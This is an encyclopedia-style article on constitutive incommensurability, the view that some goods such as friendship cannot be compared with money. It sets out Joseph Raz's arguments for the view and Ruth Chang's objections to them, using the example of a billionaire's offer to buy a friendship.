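# Constitutive incommensurability: goods whose nature forbids trading them

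## The claim that some goods cannot be compared with money

Constitutive incommensurability is the doctrine, in the philosophy of value, that certain goods cannot be compared with money, and that this is part of what makes them the goods they are. The usual example is friendship. In the best-known version, a person who believes that a friendship is worth more than, less than, or exactly as much as some sum of money is not capable of having friends. The doctrine belongs to the study of practical reason, or how people ought to decide what to do. Legal scholars are also interested in it, because so much public policy weighs money against life, health and landscape.

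Much of the discussion concerns one example. In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* (2001), the philosopher Ruth Chang imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her, on a whim but in all seriousness, a million dollars to end her friendship with her close friend Eve. Most people would refuse, and many would take offence. We can learn something from the refusal about the person who refuses, and perhaps about what friendship requires. Whether we can also learn how the friendship and the million dollars compare in value is a separate and harder question.

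### Four claims about a refusal

Someone who says that friendship "has no price" may have any of four claims in mind:

1. A friend would not sell the friendship.
2. A friend would not even weigh the offer.
3. Friendship and money share no common unit, such as dollars, in which the value of both can be stated.
4. Neither the friendship nor the money is better than the other, and they are not equally good.

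Only the last of these claims implies that the friendship and the money are incomparable, and the doctrine depends on it. The other three could all be true even if the last one were false.

A refusal to sell need not mean that the goods can't be compared. A woman who won't trade her house for a bicycle refuses because the house is better, and the person who turns down the billionaire may have the same sort of reason. At first sight, the belief that a friendship is better than a million dollars explains the refusal more easily than the belief that neither is better, since someone who thinks neither is better has as yet no reason to keep the friendship rather than take the money.

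Refusing to consider an offer goes further than refusing to sell. Joseph Raz, the legal and political philosopher who originated the doctrine, wrote that only people who "would not even consider exchanges of money for friendship" are capable of having friends. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) answers that people decline to consider an option for many reasons unrelated to how good it is, such as having promised not to consider it or having no time. An editor who returns a late prize entry unread has learned nothing about how it compares with the books on the shortlist. There is even some tension between refusing to weigh two things and judging them incomparable, because a person seems to reach that judgement by weighing them and failing to rank them.

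Chang also distinguishes considering an offer from accepting it. A listener can keep an open mind about whether heavy metal is as good as classical music while strongly suspecting that it is not. Similarly, a person might consider the billionaire's offer and then turn it down. Eve might be hurt to hear of it, perhaps rightly, but the person would not have sold the friendship.

Two things can lack a common unit and still be comparable. The step from "no common unit" to "incomparable" is the most tempting of the three, partly because philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for both. The word comes from Greek mathematics. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recounts that the Pythagoreans found they could not express the side of a square and its diagonal as a ratio of whole numbers. No unit of length, however small, goes a whole number of times into both. Yet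 the two lengths can be compared, since the diagonal is longer than the side.

Goods can also be ranked without a common unit. In her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject, Chang writes that one course of action can be morally better than another "without being better by 2.34 units". Her plainest example, from the 2001 article, is that a friendship is better than some bubble gum, even though no unit plausibly measures the value of both. A person can also rank two friendships without a unit if one is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one.

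### Comparable, incomparable and on a par

A value bearer is a particular thing that has value, such as a painting, a career or the friendship between two people. Philosophers distinguish value bearers from abstract values such as beauty or loyalty, which the bearers display to different degrees. Two value bearers are comparable if some positive value relation holds between them, such as "better than", "worse than" or "equally good", and incomparable if none does. A positive relation specifies how two items stand to each other. "Not better than" is not positive, because an item that is not better than another might be worse, equally good, or neither.

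Strictly, a comparison must also be made in some respect. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy but may be worse in a pie. Chang argues that "better" has no clear sense when no respect is stated or implied. In the friendship case, the respect is something like intrinsic worth, the value a thing has for its own sake. Her 2001 article does not develop this refinement further because the arguments it discusses do not depend on it.

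Any two goods that share a unit are comparable, but goods can be comparable without sharing one. A list of priorities, for example, gives only the order of its items, whereas with a yardstick we can measure the difference between two planks in feet and work out whether one is twice as long as the other. Some comparisons fall in between. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that we can say only roughly how much better a poet is than a historian, and somewhat less roughly how much better one poet is than another.

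*Incommensurable Values*, a survey by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), describes the standard candidate for a truly incomparable pair, which comes from Raz. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and a successful career as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay, ought to be better than the musical one. Many people do not judge it to be better. So the original careers were not equal, and if neither was better, they look incomparable. Some philosophers resist the last step and say that one career is better but we cannot know which, or that "better" is too vague a word to settle the matter.

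Others, including Chang, add a fourth positive relation called parity. Two items on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. We can set parity aside in the argument about friendship and money by assuming, as Chang does in her 2001 article, that better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations.

Defenders of constitutive incommensurability trace friendship's incomparability with money to the attitudes a person must have to be a friend. By contrast, the argument about Raz's two careers does not depend on what a lawyer or a clarinettist must feel or believe. A clarinettist who thought her career better or worse than a lawyer's would still be a clarinettist.

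(Raz and his fellow defender Elizabeth Anderson write "incommensurable" where Chang writes "incomparable". Her usage is the clearer one, since it leaves the older word free for the lack of a common unit, but the doctrine has kept its original name.)

### What the money stands for

Money has little or no value apart from what people do with it, so comparing friendship with money means comparing friendship with whatever the money would buy. Whether Chang should accept the billionaire's offer therefore depends heavily on how she would use the money. Suppose that her mother is dying and that a million-dollar operation would save her. Chang thinks she clearly ought to take the money, because her mother's life is worth more than the friendship. In this case the friendship is comparable with a million dollars and is worth less. If she would spend the money on a yacht, a summer home in St Tropez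 or a private ski slope, the answer is much less obvious.

Chang takes "money" in the friendship example to stand for mere market goods, because the defenders' case is strongest when the money would buy something like a yacht. Mere market goods are things money buys that do not themselves secure life, health, freedom or friendship. They include a new car, a cruise and a fine meal, but not a course of antibiotics.

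The restriction is fair, but it weakens the doctrine. A family behind on its rent would spend very little of a million dollars on mere market goods, at least at first. The arguments about friendship and yachts therefore do not show that this family could not compare a friendship with the money.

### How an attitude could settle a comparison

The word "constitutive" is easiest to understand through games. Chess players learn two kinds of rules. Some are advice, such as to castle early, and a player who ignores them plays chess badly. Others are constitutive, which means they make the game what it is. Someone who deliberately moves a bishop like a rook is not playing chess.

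A certain unwillingness to trade may be constitutive of friendship, as the bishop's move is constitutive of chess. A person who forgets birthdays is a poor friend, but still a friend. If he would drop any of the people around him for the price of a box of sweets, it seems wrong to call him even a poor friend, because his relationship with them seems to be of some other kind.

All the arguments for constitutive incommensurability start from a thought of this kind, and Chang finds the same two steps in each:

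1. Certain attitudes or actions make a good the good it is, so that a person who lacks them does not have that good.
2. Those attitudes or actions settle whether the good is comparable with other goods.

The second step derives the incomparability of friendship and money from what a friend must feel and do. Most people would expect the facts about value to come first and sensible attitudes to follow from them. If a friendship and a sum of money were in fact comparable, it would be odd for friendship to require people to act and feel as though they were not. Chang asks why being a friend would include a requirement that might conflict with the truth. The defenders answer, in effect, that there is no prior truth about comparability for it to conflict with.

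Chess also illustrates the difficulty of inferring incomparability from a refusal to trade. Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, to judge exchanges. The king usually gets no number because no rule allows a player to give it up and play on, so there are no exchanges for a number to guide. One might say that the rules make the king incomparable with the other pieces, or equally that they make it better than all the others put together, which is a comparison. The ban on trading is the same on either description. If friendship is like this, we cannot tell from a friend's refusal to trade alone which description is right, and the defenders need a further argument to get from that attitude to incomparability.

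Raz and Anderson give different arguments for the claim that some goods cannot be compared with money. Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues from what a refusal to trade symbolises. Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) and a 1997 essay, argues from the different kinds of attitude that different goods call for. Chang's 2001 article is the main criticism of both. She grants Raz, for the sake of argument, that refusing to trade a friendship for money and feeling indignant at the suggestion are constitutive of friendship, but she denies that this makes friendship and money incomparable.

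### Lives, landscapes and political freedom

The doctrine matters beyond friendship because its defenders also apply it to other goods, and Chang lists public decisions that it would affect. A government must decide how much to spend on rescuing sailors from a sunken submarine. The Ford Motor Company compares two designs for its Pinto car, one of which saves $100 million but carries a significantly higher probability of deaths. A mining company can make money by stripping the side of a beautiful mountain. Opponents of campaign finance laws in the United States appeal to the constitutional right to free speech, and if free speech is incomparable with money, it is unclear whether their objection still holds.

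The distinction between having no common unit and being incomparable matters in such cases. If human lives and safety equipment only lack a common unit, a government setting workplace safety standards cannot accurately state the value of the lives saved in dollars and subtract the cost of the equipment. Chang accepts that this would be a problem for cost-benefit analysis of this kind. But officials could still judge the safer standard better, all things considered, as one judges a friendship better than bubble gum. They could not make that judgment if lives and equipment were incomparable.

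Scholars disagree about what this implies for the decision itself. Chang holds that a choice between incomparable options cannot be justified, so reason cannot guide the officials. The economist Amartya Sen, whose view Andersson and Hsieh describe, asks only that a person choose an option that is not worse than any other. Neither of two incomparable options is worse than the other, so Ford could justifiably have built either car. Neither view is likely to satisfy someone who objects to Ford's pricing its customers' lives, since that person presumably thinks Ford should have built the safer car. To defend that conclusion, she must either claim that the lives were worth more than the $100 million, which is a comparison, or identify an obligation to the customers that settles the matter without one. Anderson takes roughly the second approach.

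## Raz on what refusing money says about a friendship

Raz applies his idea to marriage as well as to friendship. Suppose a stranger offers a woman a great deal of money to leave her husband for a month. She will probably refuse and be indignant that anyone thought she might accept. *Incommensurable Values* recounts this example and reports that Raz traces the indignation partly to what certain actions symbolise. The indignation also distinguishes the offer from ordinary haggling. If a low bid for her car annoyed her, a higher one would put that right, whereas a higher bid for the month would probably make her angrier.

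Raz holds that people cannot be friends or spouses at all unless they would turn down money for the relationship and resent the suggestion that they might take it. He calls friendship and marriage social forms, which are defined by shared beliefs, folklore, high culture and common metaphors. These conventions also settle how friends and spouses should behave. In Chang's example, a friend might listen to Eve when she is depressed or take her to a film, but friendship rules out using her low spirits to get a favour from her. On Raz's view, the same conventions require friends to refuse money for a friendship and resent the suggestion. Chang grants him this, so the dispute is over what a friend must believe in order to respond that way.

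### Cash in hand and a better-paid job

People do give up friendships for money when they take a better-paid job in a distant city, knowing that a close friendship will probably dwindle to holiday cards, and nobody finds this insulting. Such a move is an indirect exchange, in which a person loses a good as a side effect of a choice that also brings money, whereas the billionaire's offer is a direct exchange of a good for cash.

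The same contrast appears in other choices between mere market goods and something of great intrinsic worth. Chang observes that many people would refuse any amount of cash to let someone die, yet would spend only a limited amount to rescue a sailor from a sunken submarine. Most would not take a lump sum for exposure to a known carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job that exposes them to one.

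Raz explains the contrast by what he calls symbolic significance. Some acts stand for an attitude. To burn the American flag is to express deep dissatisfaction with the country's policies or way of life, and not just to destroy some cloth. In the same way, taking cash to stop seeing a friend stands for a lack of respect for her, and refusing the cash stands for a high regard for the friendship. Moving away for work has no such meaning. Companionship, Raz writes, is "one ingredient in a complex pattern of life" that also includes work, and people may legitimately strike their own balance between the ingredients. (He allows that some balances would still show disloyalty.)

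In her thesis, Chang doubts that the distinction can explain why friends should not even weigh a cash offer. She imagines being offered a million dollars to chop down large weeds in the Australian outback, a job that would end her closeness with Eve. To keep other considerations out of the case, she stipulates that the work is neither pleasant nor painful, that she has no great skill at it, and that it teaches her nothing useful. Most people would still see nothing wrong in her weighing the job's merits, so she asks why it would be wrong to weigh the billionaire's offer. Eve might be more hurt in the billionaire's case, but the question is whether she would have grounds to be. Saying that only a person of weak character would consider selling a friend doesn't help either, because it assumes the wrongness it should explain.

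Raz can fairly reply that the two cases differ in what they symbolise, and that symbols depend on convention. A £20 note is an awkward birthday present for a colleague and a £20 scarf is not, even if the colleague would get more use out of the money. Likewise, two trades could involve the same gains and losses but mean different things. Chang's example even helps him a little, since she concludes that taking the weed-chopping job, unlike considering it, does seem to violate a norm of friendship. Once the job amounts to little more than cash, people judge it more as they judge cash. The outback case is a problem for a ban on weighing, but Raz can keep his contrast between direct and indirect exchange.

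### The argument by elimination

Refusing money can express high regard for a friendship only if the person who refuses has some suitable belief. Raz assumes that this belief must be about how the friendship and the money compare. Chang reconstructs the next part of his reasoning, which he does not set out in steps, as an argument by elimination.

A friend who refuses the money can't believe that the friendship is worse than the money, because that belief could hardly explain a high regard for the friendship. Nor can the friend believe that the two are equally good, because a refusal based on that belief would express as much regard for the money as for the friendship.

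Raz gives two reasons for rejecting the much more promising explanation, that people refuse the money because they believe the friendship is better. First, someone who believed this ought to be willing to pay that sum for the friendship, and people are not willing. (Chang remarks that her friendship with Eve would be a bargain at $99.99.) The belief would explain only why friends refuse to sell, but they seem to refuse to buy as well.

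Raz's other reason is that, he thinks, most of us on reflection do not condemn people who forgo friendship for money. In his view, anyone who ranks friendship above money has to condemn them as people who "act wrongly and against reason", and some of us do. But he thinks most of us see them much as we see people who neglect their musical abilities to pursue other goals: "Their life is impoverished in certain respects, but enriched in others."

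Once it is ruled out that the friend believes friendship is worse than, equal to or better than money, Raz concludes that the friend's refusal expresses high regard because the friend believes the two are incomparable. He adds that this belief itself has symbolic significance. Chang reads him as proposing that the belief symbolises high regard, and that the refusal and the indignation get their meaning from it. She finds the text unclear here, and points out that flag-burning works differently because the protester's belief that some policy is despicable need not symbolise anything. Beliefs can be symbolic, though, as when a father shows his pride in his ten-year-old daughter by believing that she could win an international competition for professionals.

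If refusal and indignation are part of being a friend, and they rest on a belief in incomparability, then that belief is part of being a friend too. *Incommensurable Values* quotes Raz's claim that "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations". Raz likens the belief to respect for the other person, which most people accept as a condition of friendship. He concludes that anyone who ranks friendship and money against each other is incapable of having friends.

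Raz argues by elimination, but the only candidates he considers are beliefs about relative merit. Chang notes the omission of other beliefs but does not press it. A juror may turn down a bribe because she believes that jurors must not take money, without having any view about how a fair verdict compares with the cash. Someone might refuse the billionaire's offer for the same kind of reason. Raz could answer that a sense of duty explains the refusal but not the high regard, since people keep promises to those they despise. But the belief that a friendship is very valuable would explain the regard, and that belief does not compare the friendship with anything. Raz's argument therefore has a gap that does not depend on Chang's own objections.

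### The friend who thinks a friendship worth more than a dollar

Chang's simplest objection involves a very small sum. Suppose she has to choose between her friendship with Eve and a dollar, which would buy a box of Cracker Jack when she was writing, and she judges that the friendship is worth more. On Raz's view, that judgement makes her incapable of being Eve's friend. This is very hard to believe. If anything, one would expect a genuine friend to make the same judgement.

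Raz could reply by using a distinction from Chang's introduction to the 1997 collection. Friends may owe it to each other to judge friendship and money incomparable when they actually face the choice, but not when they discuss it philosophically. A friend could then say in a seminar that Eve is worth more than a dollar without compromising the friendship. This reply does not go far enough, because someone who receives a real offer of a dollar and thinks Eve is worth vastly more is no worse a friend for thinking so.

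Raz might instead concede that a friendship is better than a dollar but maintain that it is incomparable with a million dollars. This would be consistent, since a good career in law can be better than a dismal career in music and incomparable with a good career in music. But it would not answer the objection, because it would undermine his argument by elimination. Friends refuse a dollar too, and with at least as much indignation. If the belief that the friendship is better can explain that refusal, Raz can no longer claim that such a belief cannot explain a refusal.

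Another objection concerns people who have never considered, even implicitly, whether friendship is comparable with money. Suppose a philosopher puts the question to someone with several long friendships. Chang finds it incredible that this person's answer could settle whether those relationships were friendships all along. She contrasts this with asking whether the person would trade a friendship for a dollar. Someone who says yes to that plausibly does not know what it is to be a friend. But a view about comparability may come from nothing more than reading philosophy, and by Raz's test, Chang's own published views would mean that she has no friends.

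Raz has a better answer, since he likens the belief to respect. People can respect a friend for decades without putting the thought into words. The belief in incomparability might also be tacit and show itself in conduct. This person never thinks of her friends when she is short of cash, and an offer to buy one of them would baffle her. What she tells the philosopher would then matter less than how she lives. But we should attribute a tacit belief to her only if it explains her conduct better than its rivals do, and her conduct fits equally well with the belief that friendship is far better than money, or that friends are not for sale. The objection from the person who has never considered the question is therefore not decisive by itself, but to answer it Raz has to return to the argument by elimination.

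### Whether incomparability can honour one side

Incomparability is symmetrical. If friendship is incomparable with money, then money is incomparable with friendship. But high regard is one-sided, and the person who turns down the billionaire looks up to friendship, not to money. Chang asks how the belief that they are incomparable, which treats both goods alike, could express more respect for one of them.

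Other examples show the difficulty. Someone might think that a limerick is incomparable with elevator music, or chocolate mousse with cheese and crackers, but saying so does not honour the mousse. In her thesis, Chang adds that the norms of friendship favour one side. People feel that swapping a friend for a luxury demeans the friendship, not the luxury. Raz's own descriptions also favour one side. He calls parents' refusal even to consider exchanging their children for money an "expression of the very high value which they place on having children".

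Raz's best reply is to appeal to convention again. A black armband honours the dead because people have agreed to read it that way, though black cloth itself has nothing to do with respect. Similarly, a social form could perhaps give the judgement of incomparability a meaning that its content lacks, and do so for friendship but not for mousse. But that convention would have to exist, and it would have to concern the strict belief that neither good is better and that they are not equal, which very few people have ever had in mind.

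They are much more likely to have in mind one of its neighbours. People say that friendship is not a mere market good, that nobody can buy or sell it like a commodity, and that money cannot replace it or make up for its loss. Beliefs like these plausibly do express high regard, and Chang thinks that Raz sometimes treats the belief in incomparability as if it were one of them. Yet none of them implies incomparability. All of them could be true if friendship were lexically superior to money, which means that any amount of friendship would be better than every amount of money. That is a comparison, and a very lopsided one. (Chang does not accept lexical superiority herself, and her own account of how friendship could be better than money is more modest.)

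The word "incomparable" adds to the confusion because it can mean "far better." A critic who calls Maurizio Pollini's performance of the Chopin Preludes incomparable means that it is far better than other performances. A diner who says there is no comparison between Le Cirque, an expensive restaurant, and McDonald's means that Le Cirque is far better. Someone who calls friendship incomparable with money in this sense expresses high regard for friendship, but she has compared the two and found friendship much better. "Friendship has no price" is ambiguous in the same way. It can mean that friendship is priceless, which is praise, or that prices do not apply to it, which need not be praise, since prices do not apply to numbers either.

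If Raz's premise is plausible only when "incomparable" means "incomparably better", and his conclusion uses the strict sense, the argument equivocates. He can deny this, since he defines the term strictly and may intend it that way throughout. But strict incomparability is symmetrical, so he then has to explain how believing in it could favour friendship. Chang's two objections therefore work best as a pair, because Raz can avoid either one only by becoming vulnerable to the other. Both survive, and together they weaken his argument more than the case of the dollar does, because they concern what the belief means and not only who holds it.

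### The lonely rich person

Raz's argument that friendship is not better than money relies on people's unwillingness to buy friends. Chang suspects that people are unwilling simply because nobody can buy a friend. Friendships grow out of care and a shared history, which money can't buy. But people can buy the conditions in which a friendship might grow. Her thesis describes someone who gives up summers at a villa in Tuscany to spend the time with Eve, and someone else who pays for a companion in the hope of making a friend. Similarly, a woman who spends her life savings on adopting a child from abroad can love the child as well as any other mother. Chang writes that recoiling from such payments is only "self-righteous squeamishness".

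Raz may say that these are indirect exchanges, which he has never objected to. So Chang constructs a direct one, in which someone offers God a yacht and God in return alters the past so that the buyer and another person have a history as friends. A rich person with an empty, friendless life would gladly accept, and Chang thinks he should. She compares him with someone who can save a human life by handing over a toaster oven. Nobody would hesitate to do so, although it directly trades a mere market good for something far more important.

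Raz does better to exempt the lonely rich person on the ground that our conventions of friendship were never meant for bargains with God than on the ground that they do not bind someone who has no friends. Raz makes the belief in incomparability a condition of being capable of friendship. If the man is capable of it, he must already have the belief while he is offering a yacht for a friend, and not only after the bargain, when he would presumably refuse to sell his friend back. In ordinary life, an open offer to buy a friendship does give offence. If a new acquaintance offered Eve $5,000 to be his friend, she would be right to feel insulted, and he would have made a friendship less likely.

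The reply accepts part of Raz's observation, that people are generally reluctant to buy friends for cash, even if they would make exceptions in desperate or magical circumstances. But it attributes this reluctance to the transaction. Eve objects to the offer of payment, and her objection does not show whether the acquaintance thinks a friendship with her is better than $5,000. People may refuse to trade in either direction because they object to the transaction itself, while still believing that friendship is better than money.

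### A ranking with three places

Raz considers a person who ranks avoiding a naked exchange of friendship for money first, having the friendship second, and having money or other commodities third.

Suppose this person has a friend and meets the billionaire. She can keep the friend and avoid the exchange, or give up the friend for the money. Keeping the friend gives her both of the things she ranks highest. Now suppose she has money and no friend, and someone offers to sell her a friendship. She ranks avoiding the exchange above having the friendship, so she keeps her money. She refuses both offers while believing that friendship is better than money.

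The job in a distant city seems to be a problem for the ranking. If friendship ranks above money, one would expect her never to leave a friend for a higher salary, even though moving doesn't directly exchange the friendship for money. Chang responds by dividing the options more finely, so that money earned through a job need not count as the same good as cash in hand. Raz can't easily object to this, though it may look a little convenient. He explained the indirect cases by saying that work is an ingredient of a life and competes with companionship on fair terms, so he can't treat a job as nothing more than its pay.

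The lonely rich person does not strictly fit the ranking, because he makes the naked exchange that the ranking puts last. Chang can still use both examples, because Raz has to show both that people refuse to buy friends and that they could not refuse if they thought friendship better. The yacht example casts doubt on whether people generally refuse, and the ranking shows that even someone who always refused might think friendship better.

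Raz writes that his argument "does not depend on denying that" a ranking like this fits people's choices. His claim, which he calls "more elusive", is that such rankings "do not represent people's actual valuations". This is his best reply to the objections, and it follows from his account of social forms. If shared beliefs and attitudes define friendship, then what matters is how people really value it. An economist can often find a ranking that fits what someone does, but if nobody thinks in terms of that ranking, it is not part of the social form.

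A little psychological evidence supports Raz. An earlier version of *Incommensurable Values* describes experiments in which Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas asked people to choose between things from different categories. Participants found it easiest to choose between money and goods that do not belong in markets, such as friendship, and they tended to pick those goods over the money. Beattie and Barlas suggest that people in such cases follow a rule instead of calculating a trade-off. If so, few people work through a three-place ranking when the billionaire calls. But the results do not favour incomparability over "better" either. People who think one option is clearly better would also choose quickly and predictably, and a person can follow a rule without believing that the things it governs are incomparable.

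### Whether friends must condemn those who choose money

If choices cannot reveal how people actually value things, Raz needs other evidence, and he looks to how people judge those who give up friendship for money. He claims that most of us do not condemn such people, and that we would if we thought friendship better than money.

Chang doubts that pursuing wealth is just one worthwhile activity among others. Someone who chooses opera over football matches, or hang-gliding over chess, makes no mistake. But suppose a person has the necessities of life but no personal relationships or luxuries, and is equally likely to succeed in finding close friends or luxuries. Chang thinks she should look for friends. We might accept her choosing spiritual communion with God over friendship, but we would not accept her choosing luxuries in the same way. Conversely, someone who has no comforts but as many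 deep relationships as her life has room for might be wrong to look for another friend. Choosing money over friendship can therefore be a mistake, depending on what else a person has.

This objection to Raz is weaker than it first appears, because he is describing what people believe, and people believe many false things. Chang argues that because the belief is false, we may doubt whether friends really hold it, but this follows only if friends are usually right about such matters. A better test is what people think of those who choose money. Raz says that folklore and high culture help to define friendship, and both contain many misers. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge loses his fiancée because he has come to care more about money, and readers judge him more harshly than they would a man who had let his piano-playing lapse. Raz could answer that Scrooge is cruel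 as well as rich, and that a reclusive investor who harmed nobody would get a milder verdict. Perhaps he would. The evidence about how people actually value friendship and money is at best mixed.

Chang's other objection is that friends could think friendship better than money even if, as Raz claims, most of them do not condemn people who choose money. Raz holds that a friend's belief that the two are incomparable belongs to the point of view of someone who takes part in friendship, and that outsiders who lack the belief make no error. But the belief that friendship is better could belong to the same point of view, so a friend could hold it without accusing an outsider who chooses money of acting against reason.

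To resist this, Raz would have to explain why one of these beliefs can be relative to a practice and the other cannot. He might say that if one option is better, people have a reason to choose it and go wrong if they ignore that reason, whereas they are free to choose either of two incomparable options. That difference is real, but if friendship is better only from the point of view of those who take part in it, the reason applies only to them, and an outsider can choose the money without going wrong. So a friend can be as tolerant as Raz says most of us are and still believe that friendship is better than money, and Raz no longer has a reason to strike that belief off the list.

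## From a friend's belief to a fact about value

A club could admit only people who believe that the earth is flat. Its members would have to hold that belief, but it would still be false. So even if friends must believe that friendship and money are incomparable, Raz still has to explain why that belief would be true.

He answers that friendship differs from the earth because people's shared beliefs help to make friendship what it is. Chang notes that he calls beliefs about the comparative merits of such goods "self-verifying". Banknotes work in a similar way. A £20 note is worth £20 because people generally believe that others will accept it, and it would lose that value if everyone stopped believing this.

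### How a practice brings a good into being

In *The Practice of Value*, Raz (2001) defends the general idea behind this answer, the social dependence of value, as he calls it. He argues that some values exist only if people have at some time had a practice that sustains them. For example, nobody could conduct an opera well before there were operas, and it would be odd to say that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a kind of excellence that had always existed.

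Friendship is a less clear case, but Raz argues that society shapes both the feeling and the actions that suit it, even though one might think that two people need only be fond of each other and willing to act on it, which could happen anywhere. He adds that we understand what a friendship is partly by understanding what a good one is like, and that some relationships are too bad to count as friendships.

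He exempts several kinds of value, including the beauty of sunsets and the value of people themselves. People may need a culture to appreciate a sunset, but its beauty doesn't depend on one. The argument from social forms therefore fits friendship and marriage much better than it fits human lives and mountainsides, which defenders of constitutive incommensurability also use as examples. If no practice creates the value of a person or a mountainside, the beliefs of people who take part in a practice cannot explain why that value is incomparable with money.

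### People who put money first

In a passage Chang quotes, Raz writes that people who say money is more important to them than friends are "neither mistaken nor do they commit a wrong". Many philosophers would treat this consequence as an objection, but Raz accepts it. Such people are incapable of having friends, and they would be mistaken only if they supposed that they could hold this view and have friends as well. On Chang's reading, this is true even of someone who fully appreciates the value of friendship and pursues money instead.

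Friendship and money are therefore incomparable for people who take part in friendship, but may well be comparable for people who do not. Chang takes Raz to hold that there is no neutral "viewpoint of reason" from which one of these answers is correct. Similarly, a chess player cannot move a bishop sideways, but a child playing with the pieces can push it wherever she likes, and it makes no sense to ask which of the two is right about bishops.

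Chang objects that this is a "mere shadow" of incomparability as philosophers usually understand it. If two careers are incomparable in merit, they are incomparable no matter who judges them. But on Raz's view, friendship and money could be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, even though both people are perfectly rational.

In her thesis, Chang adds an analogy from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Nobody can coherently think "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't", yet a person can believe it is raining when it is dry. In the same way, friends may be unable to judge that friendship and money are comparable even if they are. Raz would reply that friendship depends on what people believe, whereas the weather does not. Chang recognizes this, and says that Raz's argument requires that practical reason constructs value.

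Andersson and Hsieh are less troubled by the relativity, writing in *Incommensurable Values* that it "remains an open question how much of a problem" it is. They point out that if choosing money over companionship is not against reason, there is no general way to resolve a conflict between the two, and the resolution depends on which convention a person has chosen to follow. This describes Raz's position fairly, but the lack of a general resolution is weaker than incomparability. For example, there may be no general way to decide whether to rest on Saturday or Sunday, but an observant Jew and an observant Christian each have a definite answer.

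### What Raz kept and what he changed

Raz's 2001 lectures show that a value can depend on a practice without being relative to it. This undermines another possible defence of the relativity, that many genuine values depend on practices. The practices that produced Greek tragedy ended long ago, but its excellence remains. Raz says that once a value comes into being, it "bears on everything, without restriction", and he rejects the view that things are valuable only in societies that think so.

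By this standard, friendship is as valuable for a miser as for anyone else. If its incomparability with money holds in the same way, it holds for the miser too, and he is mistaken when he ranks money higher. But if it holds only for people who have friends, it is more like a rule for taking part in friendship than a fact about friendship's value.

Raz also loosens the connection between a value and people's beliefs about it. In 1986 he held that a person needs the right belief about friendship and money to have friends. In the lectures he allows that people can sustain a value while understanding it dimly, or even while mistaking it for something else. They need only behave roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they think that behaviour worthwhile. By this test, people could keep friendship going for centuries while being wrong about how it compares with money.

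Raz also doesn't think that a practice is usually the reason why something is valuable. He says that flowers are suitable birthday presents partly because other people think so, but that other people's admiration is not what makes lilies beautiful. The second step of his earlier argument requires the comparison between friendship and money to be like the birthday present. Refusing cash for a friend may well be like that, since the refusal is fitting partly because friends expect it. But how good a friendship is compared with a yacht seems more like the beauty of the lilies, because we would explain it by the trust and company that friends give each other rather than by what other people think about yachts.

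### Two customs of marriage

Two imaginary societies illustrate this relativity. In the first, families negotiate a dowry before a wedding, and husbands and wives cheerfully say that a good marriage is worth more than any dowry. The dowry alone would not show that they believe this, because a payment can mean different things in different places. In the second, nobody pays anything when a couple marries, and spouses believe, as Raz thinks they must, that marriage and money are incomparable. Ana marries in the first society, with a dowry of £30,000, and Britta marries in the second.

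Ana says that her marriage is better than £30,000 and that Britta's is too. Britta says that neither marriage is better than the money, worse than it, or equally good. If such beliefs are self-verifying, each woman is right within her own practice, and their disagreement is only apparent. Raz himself mentions this as a standard complaint against radical relativism, though he thinks its force is debatable.

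Suppose that Ana's brother marries Britta's sister, and each keeps the beliefs they grew up with. Their marriage is better than £30,000 for him and incomparable with it for her. Both would refuse an offer of the money to separate, but nothing about their marriage could show which of them is right about its value.

A milder form of relativity would avoid this result. Raz accepts that a principle that holds everywhere can call for different conduct in different places, as when one should do as the Romans do in Rome. Perhaps spouses everywhere owe each other respect, and respect rules out talk of prices in Britta's society but not in Ana's. This would explain why the two women behave differently. But only the appropriate behaviour would vary, so marriage could still be better than £30,000 in both places.

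Raz's lectures also offer a way to keep the incomparability without making it relative. He argues that we judge many things as members of a kind. Features that make a Byzantine church excellent would spoil a Gothic one, yet we can call both good without contradicting ourselves. He applies the same idea to incompatible forms of marriage, each of which can be valuable. Ana and Britta might then have marriages of different kinds. Ana's kind would be better than £30,000, Britta's would be incomparable with that sum, and both claims would be true for everyone.

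This is the most promising version of the second step, but it has two drawbacks. It makes incomparability with money a feature of some forms of marriage, not of marriage as such. It also implies that anyone who thought money better than a marriage like Britta's would be mistaken, which Raz denied in 1986. He could say that someone who declares money more important is usually describing a plan of life, not ranking two goods, and that a person may reasonably choose either of two incomparable options. He would then have to give up only the claim that a comparison made from outside cannot be false.

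He would still need to show that the marriage and the money are incomparable, because sorting things into kinds does not show how they compare. Raz notes that his point about the churches applies mainly to judgements that each is good, not to judgements about which is better. He thinks works of different kinds are quite often incomparable, but that would have to be shown case by case.

### Better from the inside, and mistaken from the outside

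Chang's point that friendship could be better than money from the inside, as marriage would be in Ana's society, also counts against the second step. If friends must hold a comparative belief, that step would make the belief true, whatever it is, so its conclusion depends on which belief they must hold. Raz identifies that belief through his argument by elimination, and the second step cannot fix that argument's weaknesses.

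Chang's claim that choosing luxuries over friendship can be a mistake has more force against this step than against the first. There Raz was only describing what people believe, but here he claims that people who put money first are not in fact mistaken. If someone with neither friends nor luxuries ought to look for friends, as Chang thinks, then the two goods can be compared even for a person who does not yet have friends.

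Raz can agree that the outsider would miss something by choosing luxuries over friendship without agreeing that friendship is better. In the lectures, he says we know that a fulfilling relationship "can make all the difference to the quality of one's life". We can know this without knowing how such a relationship compares in value with a yacht. But this knowledge makes it harder to treat her choice as beyond criticism, especially if she would gain only cruises and fine meals by giving up friendship. A single mistaken choice of this kind would refute the claim that people who put money first are never mistaken.

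### When a practice is wrong

A shared belief may also be confused. In her thesis, Chang argues that a practice of ranking one thing above another, or of refusing to compare them, does not settle how they actually compare. Some practices are better than others, and to criticise a practice we have to appeal to values that do not depend on it. When duelling was customary, for example, a gentleman who paused to weigh an insult against his life might have lost his standing as a man of honour. Even if every man of honour had to believe that honour and life were incomparable, it would not follow that they were.

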